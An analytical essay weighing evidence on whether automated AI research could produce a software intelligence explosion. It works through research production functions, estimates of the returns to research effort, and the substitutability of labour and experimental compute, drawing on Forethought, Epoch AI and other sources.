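Uneven automation can also stall progress when AI improves some parts of a training system and leaves others alone. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two algorithms that are both necessary for training. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are their efficiencies and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency $A$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose both start at 1, so $A$ is 0.5, and AI helps improve only $A_2$. Doubling $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by a third. Making $A_2$ ten times better raises it by 82%, and even an infinitely efficient second algorithm could only double it. Progress may accelerate at first, because a better $A_2$ gives a better model, which improves $A_2$ further. But the first algorithm soon uses nearly all the compute, and the acceleration ends unless AI learns to improve that algorithm as well. Cunningham and colleagues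 call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. For example, if a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip) already runs at 50% efficiency, it can become at most twice as fast. Some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster. They expect less help with architectures, the basic designs of models, which take far more resources to test. If that is right, early measurements of AI's contribution could be misleading, because large gains on easily checked parts would be little evidence of how much AI can help with the parts that later limit progress. As in the apple-picking model, though, the better AI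 produced by a burst of progress might be able to improve the parts that earlier AI couldn't.

### What researchers expect to keep doing

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the language model Tülu 3, thinks the hard part of AI research is making many things work at once. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that agents can optimise a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a model with lower error is not always more useful, and a good researcher has to improve many measures together. Lambert attributes over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, to gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He also remembers excitement during his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would find new model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

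Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, gives an example from Tülu 3. The team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following data also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find, and nobody could have reached it by steadily improving one score. The example shows why a researcher might need to look at results the experiment wasn't meant to produce, but it doesn't rule out agents getting lucky too, especially if they can try thousands of datasets.

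Lambert's second argument is that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and fewer could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to hit the same limit, since copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. This could weaken the case for an explosion more than he claims. Tadepalli's estimates of both returns come from years when most researchers were human, and both returns are proportional to $\lambda$. If automated researchers duplicate each other's work more than humans do, $\lambda$ will be lower than in those years. A fall of about 7% would reduce the efficiency returns from 1.07 to below one.

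He also argues that company leaders will keep deciding which projects get chips, and that they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems for isolated experiments. He describes this as a fairly small source of friction.

Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and basic model research, including the choice of training settings, and thinks it might soon count as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. But he doubts that this will lead to new paradigms or a fast takeoff, and he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect AI to transform the economy fairly soon.

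*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar distinction from interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones.

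A researcher at a frontier company described the same skill as a threshold, saying that human time stops being a constraint once a model can reliably judge its own answers. On that view, judgement is one more task for AI to learn, and learning it would remove most of the bottleneck at once.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. This split is hard to interpret because people inside the companies see the newest systems first, but people who expect AI research to be automated are also more likely to join, and the companies benefit from high expectations. Academics told Field and colleagues that their own culture rewards scepticism. The sample also wasn't random, and 25 of the 182 people invited accepted. The interviews are more than a year old, so the researchers were judging what would be hard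 before they had used the agents of 2026.

### Outrunning the bottleneck

Some proponents of short timelines assume that AI can already do every research task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from AI that can fully automate AI research and examines whether software progress would then accelerate on fixed hardware. It therefore doesn't answer the objection that some research tasks will stay with humans.

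Proponents have a better reply in Tadepalli's model, where people always keep some of the work. Even at σ = 0, cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 10 times human output to 100 times, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the ceiling to 1,000 times. The bottleneck remains, but it can loosen faster than ideas get harder to find. One professor also told Field and colleagues that once humans become the bottleneck, companies will do all they can to remove them.

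This reply fails if AI can never do some of the tasks. Suppose 5% of the work is permanently beyond AI. Output then stays capped at 20 times the human level if σ is 0, or about 2,200 times if σ is 0.61, and self-sustaining acceleration eventually stops in both cases. But a laboratory that got anywhere near 2,200 times its human output might transform the world before the acceleration stopped. A permanent human share therefore rules out short timelines only if it is large or σ is low.

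Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on how fast the human share is shrinking. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99% to 74%. Tadepalli's estimates imply that the human share should shrink by about 65% in five months, but Anthropic's shrank by 25%. Putting this slower rate into the formula, with σ still at 0.61, gives capability returns of about 0.95, just under the threshold. The figures cover only one company over five months, and completing work with little supervision is harder than succeeding half the time. Automation may also have been speeding up within those months. Still, the comparison suggests that the capability returns estimate of 3.45 could be much too high.

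Anthropic has better data that it has not published. As Tadepalli explains, the company sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it, but released only aggregate shares. An aggregate can rise quickly because AI is finishing off the easy categories, while others haven't moved at all. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research and depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Ratings for each category, repeated every few months, would show whether the same tasks remain unautomated and how much staff time they take.

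## Whether new ideas become harder to find

Even if AI took over every research task, progress could slow down, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that computer chips, agriculture and drug development kept up a steady pace only by employing more and more researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that across the US economy, research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by only 1.41%. By the end of the period, research effort was nearly thirty times its 1948 level, and productivity was about two and a half times as high.

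Bloom and colleagues estimate from these data that the returns to research effort, $r$, are about 0.32 for the US economy. If AI research had the same returns, each doubling of software quality would take more than four times as long as the one before, and even an enormous automated workforce would soon progress very slowly.

Proponents of short timelines mostly accept that ideas get harder to find. But they argue that an automated workforce would grow much faster than a human one, because every improvement in AI would make the workforce larger or more capable. The dispute is over which effect is stronger.

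### The research production function

The equation that Chan and colleagues use for software growth, a standard one in economics, includes both effects:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software quality and $E$ is research labour. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by $2^{\lambda}$, which is less than double if they duplicate some of each other's work.

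The other exponent, $\beta$, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If $\beta$ is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks. If $\beta$ is above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

Once AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues take $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by $A$ gives

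$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the percentage growth rate of software quality. It rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so growth accelerates only if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the previous one.

The assumption that $E = kA$ is exactly right when $A$ measures how cheaply a company can run a model of fixed ability, since halving the cost doubles the number of copies. If $A$ measures training efficiency instead, a higher $A$ makes each researcher more capable without adding researchers. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the "effective number" of researchers rises in proportion, which they admit is questionable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also makes labour proportional to software quality,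 in a simulation that holds compute constant.

Forethought's earlier report gives a simpler illustration. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

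Ideas get harder to find in both versions. At the dividing line between them, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Showing that AI research needs more and more effort is therefore not enough to defeat the case for an explosion. Computer hardware also needed ever more researchers, yet Forethought cites estimates of $r$ of about 7 for hardware and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. It warns that both may be too high. The estimates also cover all research spending, so the returns to labour alone would be lower.

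### Estimates of the returns

The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have been growing exponentially for a long time, but otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong. A team would make some progress even if it never grew, and this method counts that progress as a result of the team's growth.

Erdil and colleagues show how large the error can be with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an $r$ of 2.4. But because Stockfish has unusually good records, Erdil and colleagues could also fit the full equation to 255 measurements of its efficiency, which gave 0.83. This result is only loosely about labour, because the input is tests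 per day, not people.

The records for AI are much poorer. Most fields have only one average rate of software progress, covering several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method. They started with a wide range of possible values, with a 90% probability of being between 0.03 and 38, and narrowed it using that rate and the number of authors publishing in the field. Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, also use author counts.

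| Field | Source | Method | Central estimate of $r$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | Full equation, yearly data | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Full equation, 255 measurements | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, author counts | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, author counts | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
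| Logic solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, author counts | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, author counts | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Three AI fields, including language models | Ho and Whitfill, in Chan and colleagues | Bayesian, author counts | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software overall | Forethought | Judgement from several estimates | 1 to 4 | About 0.5–2 with hardware fixed |

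The ranges in the Bayesian rows are 90% intervals. Ho and Whitfill's highest interval, which lies just above 1, is for language models, the most relevant field. But this interval only reflects uncertainty within the equation. If the author count is a poor measure of research effort, the true value could easily lie outside it.

The chess estimate isn't conclusive evidence for the critics either, because 0.83 is only a little more than one standard error below 1. But it does raise doubt about the other estimates. In chess, simple division gave an answer almost three times too high, and Erdil and colleagues could detect this only because they had frequent measurements. For AI, the Bayesian method and simple division give similar figures, at 1.44 and 1.45 for computer vision and 1.58 and 1.66 for reinforcement learning. If the AI estimates contain the same error, the available data would not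 reveal it.

Critics who rely on the economy-wide figure of 0.32 have a similar problem. Erdil and colleagues tested whether Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort had any effect on US productivity, and they couldn't rule out that it had none ($p = 0.13$). Both series rise steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in research drove US productivity must believe it for other reasons. Good reasons may well exist, but with so little support from the data, 0.32 is an unreliable guide to AI.

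### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work out what the more optimistic estimates would mean. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes $2^{-0.39}$, or about 76%, as long as the last. For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and round up to nine doublings:

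$$4.5\ \text{months}\times\frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76}\approx 17\ \text{months}$$

By then, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

If instead $\lambda = 0.83$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives the same $r$ as chess, each doubling takes about 12.5% longer than the last. The same nine doublings take about 68 months, compared with about 40 if the pace never changed. Both values of $r$, 0.83 and 1.39, are well within the range of published estimates.

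The 17-month figure also depends on $\lambda$ itself. If $\lambda$ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers ever duplicate each other's work. The data barely constrain $\lambda$, and for computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02. Keeping $r$ at 1.39 but lowering $\lambda$ to 1 raises the result from 17 months to 23, and lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 raises it to 44. So even with a precise estimate of $r$, forecasters would know whether progress accelerates but not how fast.

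In another respect, the calculation is conservative because it starts from today's pace. A company that had just automated all its research would presumably speed up sharply and immediately. Forethought guesses that software would then double every month or two.

This jump matters a great deal if $r$ is below 1. In Forethought's example, $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, starting from systems that could already do all AI research. Diminishing returns would prevent self-sustaining acceleration here, but not very rapid change. A critic who cites them against short timelines also has to argue that this first burst would be small, or that a thirtyfold improvement wouldn't be enough to transform the economy.

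Proponents need $r$ to stay high for a long time. In Chan and colleagues' example, software has to become about 370 times better before progress is ten times faster, and $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Forethought doubts that these limits lie just above human ability, because it expects that training the first systems able to automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a middle possibility, in which progress accelerates strongly for a while and then slows as the ideas within one research approach run out, though a new approach could restart the acceleration.

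### Errors in both directions

All the AI estimates come from years in which compute grew very fast, so they probably overstate $r$. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains one way this could happen. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so a company can get more out of an old idea just by scaling up.

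Epoch AI's example compares a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In training runs of $10^{15}$ calculations, the transformer is 6.3 times as efficient. The advantage grows to 26 times at $3\times10^{16}$, and extending the trend to $10^{23}$ gives more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two innovations, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is typical, much past software progress would have been impossible on a fixed stock of chips.

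The 20,000 figure is uncertain, however, because the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ calculations and nobody tested the trend over the five orders of magnitude beyond that. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and improvements in data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI points out that models recently kept improving without much growth in training compute.

Forethought adds that each new scale of computing may have made new easy discoveries possible, which would not happen if hardware stayed constant. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower $r$ further, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports divergent results from two models of how well labour can replace compute.

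The published AI estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues don't know how similar the returns to research are for the two. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and cheaper hardware explains only part of this. If inference efficiency grew faster than training efficiency for the same research effort, the true $r$ would be higher. But Tadepalli's estimate from output per unit of compute was only 1.07.

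Measuring research effort by counting authors can make $r$ too low or too high. A narrow count may start from a small base and grow faster than the wider research effort that feeds into a field, which makes $r$ too low. A count of published authors also misses company researchers who don't publish, and if their number has grown faster, $r$ is too high. The computer vision estimate implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. Replacing this with 2.4-fold, the growth in frontier companies' staff that Tadepalli used, would lower the simple ratio from 1.45 to about 1.06. The two growth rates come from different periods, so this only illustrates how sensitive the result is to the growth rate used.

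Leaving out post-training makes the estimate of $r$ too low. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training innovation usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. The author counts may include the researchers behind such gains, while the output measure omits the gains. Forethought thinks that including post-training and faster-running models could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Both factors are rough guesses, and they are the main reason Forethought's range for $r$ extends as high as 4.

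Estimates of $r$ for language models may also assume too little software progress. Epoch AI says that some assumed threefold progress a year, while its own best guess is now tenfold. It thinks correcting this would raise $r$ several-fold. Dividing the logarithms of the two rates suggests that $r$ would only about double, since the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3. Some of the faster progress may also be recent, in which case it shouldn't be compared with research effort from earlier years.

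After weighing the faster progress against the effects of scale, Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than it did before, but still possible. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic and say the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent one. The central estimates are consistent with that conclusion, but the errors on both sides are so large that the estimates only weakly support either view.

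### What would narrow the range

Most of the Bayesian intervals include 1 because the method starts from very wide ranges and has only one average rate of progress per field to narrow them. It also takes that rate as given, although the rate for AI software is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year. Even if research effort were known to have grown exactly 2.4-fold a year, dividing the logarithm of software progress by that of research effort would give an $r$ between 0.8 and 4.5, before allowing for the errors that simple division can introduce.

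A series of software efficiency measurements would help much more than another average. The equation has three unknowns, including a constant for the overall productivity of research, so Erdil and colleagues need measurements from at least four dates to estimate them, and more when the data are noisy. AI companies could measure software efficiency every few months by training models with old and new methods, using the same compute. They would need to include post-training and repeat the comparison at several scales to separate the effect of new ideas from the benefits of larger training runs. Separate figures for inference would show how fast the automated workforce could grow.

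Better figures for research effort matter just as much, and Chan and colleagues want companies to report a breakdown of their research spending, which is still missing. But companies hire more people when a line of research looks promising, so effort and progress can rise together even if the extra people contribute little. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed the effort put into chess programming without affecting progress in any other way, and found nothing suitable. A laboratory could avoid this problem by randomly assigning staff and compute to similar projects.

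The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that experiments in the next year or two may reveal little, because AI systems probably won't be able to do all of AI research by then. On this view, their returns will diminish whether or not a fully automated system could sustain an explosion. That is a good reason not to infer $r$ from today's agents alone. Experiments with human researchers avoid this problem only if automated researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

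In Burtsev's model, faster AI progress would not by itself show that research has become self-amplifying, because more money, people or compute can also speed it up. Conversely, a system that has just crossed the threshold for self-amplification may at first accelerate too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from ordinary progress. To tell the two apart, Burtsev proposes measuring, over several generations of AI, how much each improvement raises later research productivity and how much harder the next improvement has become.

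## Computing power for experiments

Before a company builds a new idea into its next model, it has to test the idea, usually by training smaller models with and without the change. These tests need chips, and adding a million researchers wouldn't add any chips. Critics therefore expect automated researchers to have to wait for the chips that human researchers use now. If so, progress would stall even if the returns to research effort, $r$, were comfortably above 1.

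AI companies spend a lot on testing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs that produced released models. The total is rough. OpenAI's figures for investors gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two. Epoch AI doubled the research figure, which OpenAI had spread over several years, and added it to the training figure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had just gone public.

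The rest of the spending also covers producing artificial training data and training models that the companies never release, which are not experiments in the strict sense. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Heavy spending on experiments shows that they are valuable, but researchers might still manage with fewer if they had to.

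### Labour and chips in one equation

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let $L$ be research labour, human or automated, $K$ experimental compute, and $F$ the research effort they produce together. Then

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

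where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and compute. $F$ takes the place of research labour in the equation for software growth, which becomes $dA/dt=A^{1-\beta}F^{\lambda}$.

Set $K$ and $L$ to 1 for the amounts a company has today, so that $F$ is 1 as well. If σ is below 1, the exponent on $L$ is negative, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as the workforce grows. With compute fixed, research effort can never exceed

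$$F_{\max}=\gamma^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With equal weights and σ at 0.7, this is $2^{7/3}$, or about 5. An unlimited supply of perfect researchers would produce only five times today's research effort. Other values of σ give very different limits (the third and fourth are rounded):

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
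| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Twenty million automated researchers would be several thousand times the present workforce of a frontier company. At that scale, the value of σ matters a good deal, though it hardly matters for a tenfold increase. The weights matter too, since raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the limit at σ = 0.7 from 5 to about 2.6.

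A limit on research effort also changes the condition for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, software progress can keep accelerating only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, the condition is the usual $r>1$.

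When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the condition becomes $(1-\gamma)r>1$. Ho and Whitfill put γ, compute's weight, at about two-thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending on salaries and research compute. This divides $r$ by three, which brings all their central estimates below 1. So the need for experimental compute could prevent a software intelligence explosion even without imposing a ceiling.

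### A number from American factories

Writers at Epoch AI took the figure of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They admitted they knew of no good estimate for AI research, but pointed out that inputs complement each other in many industries. If AI research resembled manufacturing, they argued, a software-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

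Tom Davidson replies at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note. He isn't sure how the Epoch AI writers reached "less than tenfold", and the equation alone doesn't imply it. A fivefold limit on research effort restricts how fast software improves at any moment, but it limits the total improvement only under a further assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

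Forethought puts the range of economic estimates at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, and Davidson doubts that any of them apply to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation would change it by a factor of thousands or more. This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but it isn't evidence for a higher value, because nobody has observed any industry over so wide a range.

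Davidson also notes that σ tends to be higher when economists measure it over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggests this may be because firms eventually invent production methods suited to whatever they have in abundance. Factories need years or decades for this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. A critic could answer that the new methods would need testing on the scarce chips, and that thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

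Another weakness is that the manufacturing estimates measure the effect of having more workers, whereas automated researchers might also be smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. If that is right, better researchers alone could produce about as much acceleration as the maximum possible at σ = 0.7. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the comparison starts from a company with no outstanding staff, which would be slower than a real one.

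### How laboratories have spent their money

The only estimate in this debate of σ for AI research itself comes from Whitfill and Wu. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when AI did little of the research. DeepMind's record is the longest and DeepSeek's the shortest.

Their method relies on prices. Suppose a company wants a given amount of research effort as cheaply as possible. If $w$ is the wage and $p$ the price of a unit of compute, the company will choose

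$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 0.7 buys 1.6 times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2.58 buys six times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ from how much the companies had shifted towards compute as it got cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

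But research may depend less on total compute than on the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. If $T$ is the training compute of a frontier model, the number of such experiments is proportional to $K/T$ and the cost of each to $pT$. Between 2014 and 2024, $p$ fell sharply, but $T$ grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Using experiments instead of compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

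Both estimates reflect the fact that the companies spent a shrinking share of their research money on wages over the decade. If compute was getting cheaper, they must have been readily replacing people with it. But if experiments were getting more expensive, the companies must have kept paying for them because they couldn't do without them.

| Data used (standard errors in brackets) | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
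|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the last row is an important exception. It counts better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, which lowers σ from 2.58 to just below 1. With equal weights, research effort could still rise on fixed compute, but only up to a limit of roughly 300-fold.

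The second version depends most on data about research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second estimate in effect depends only on how staff numbers changed with prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

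Epoch AI's later breakdown suggests that the ratio was far off. If final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending, everything else took about nine times as much as those runs, rather than a third as much. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but one that changed over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and a stronger verdict in either direction would be hard to defend.

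### Whether experiments must keep getting bigger

The choice between the two versions decides most of the dispute. Better algorithms let a company train a model of fixed ability with less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. Improving the software then increases both inputs to research: automated labour becomes $AL$ and experimental compute becomes $AK$. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so

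$$F(AK,AL)=A\,F(K,L)$$

Putting this into the growth equation gives $dA/dt$ proportional to $A^{1-\beta+\lambda}$. Growth accelerates whenever $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, and σ no longer matters. Forethought makes this argument in words and says it "pulls the rug out" from under the objection. The argument requires the compute needed per experiment to fall about as fast as the compute needed per automated researcher. If it falls more slowly and σ is below 1, experiments still hold back progress.

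The argument fails if useful experiments require near-frontier models. Better algorithms make the frontier model more capable as well as the test models, so $A$ cancels out of the ratio $AK/AT$, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. It could stop making its best model more capable for a while and use the compute this saves to run more copies of it and more tests, but its AI researchers would then grow in number without becoming more capable.

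Davidson doubts that experiments have to stay near the frontier, because researchers might learn to predict large runs from smaller and smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were as informative as a full run, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full run. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-time gain of this kind changes neither σ nor the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller fractions of a full run were enough. Algorithms that help only at large scale would make that difficult.

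Davidson's second reply is that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of these experiments that the world could run has fallen considerably over ten years, yet he sees no sign of a slowdown. This is a strong point against σ near zero, since with fixed proportions extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. Critics can answer that larger training runs were a source of algorithmic gains during those years. In that case, the decade doesn't show what would happen once neither training runs nor the stock of chips could grow.

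### Getting more from each experiment

Abundant researchers could also waste less compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run, stopping unpromising ones early and speeding up every piece of code involved. A washing-machine factory with unlimited engineers has far less room for such savings, which is another reason to distrust estimates from manufacturing. After discussing this with AI researchers, Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited, superhuman researchers couldn't speed up progress at least tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't manage thirtyfold. He therefore expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1.

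Critics can accept all these savings and still expect progress to slow. They can argue that once researchers have made experiments as efficient as they can, harder ideas will need more experiments, which only more chips can provide. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic might also accept a low maximum speed, and says this option is worth exploring. METR's NanoGPT agents used their chips inefficiently, but the argument concerns AI at least as good as the best human researchers.

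Davidson adds that AI might improve by some route that needs few expensive experiments, such as better data or better software around existing models. The production function assumes that the scarcest input limits research. But if there are several independent routes to better AI, only the most promising one has to avoid the bottleneck. Critics would then have to show that compute limits every route, which is much harder. Proponents, however, have yet to show that any single route could sustain an intelligence explosion from start to finish.

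### A decade of growing compute

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to a low σ because of what it implies about the past. By his estimate, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep learning boom, while research labour grew by only three or four. If σ is 0.7 and compute and labour have equal weights today, the equation implies that compute was so scarce in 2012, at a hundred-millionth of today's level with about a three-thousandth of today's labour, that doubling the number of researchers would have increased research effort by only 0.7%. This is very hard to believe of a period when a few people's ideas made an enormous difference.

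Greenblatt also points out that if σ were below 1, companies would spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share has grown. Together, these are probably the best arguments against the simple version of the objection. They are much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The number of such experiments has changed far less than total compute, and each has become more expensive, so a low σ would predict a growing compute bill.

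Greenblatt's thought experiment applies to both versions. In it, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. The company would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. Greenblatt finds it suspicious that better researchers would speed up progress so much up to exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff, but very little beyond it.

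A critic can explain the coincidence, however. Companies choose how many chips to buy and how many people to hire, and they try to avoid leaving either idle. The slow company would have bought fewer chips. Today's balance may therefore be close to the point where extra labour starts to lose its value, because the companies aimed for it. This explanation is less convincing for the quality of labour than for its quantity, since no company can simply hire researchers who think ten times faster.

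An extreme case shows that σ can't stay below 1 however much labour is added. Forethought credits Greenblatt with the idea that infinitely many AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing its arithmetic in their heads, which would replace compute with labour entirely. Nobody proposes this as a practical method, and automated researchers themselves run on chips.

After weighing all this, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This estimate assumes fixed hardware, but spending on compute is rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Part of that spending goes to serving customers, and companies can run more near-frontier experiments only if their research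 compute grows faster than the size of training runs. But as long as the growth continues, a limit on software-only acceleration is not enough to refute short timelines.

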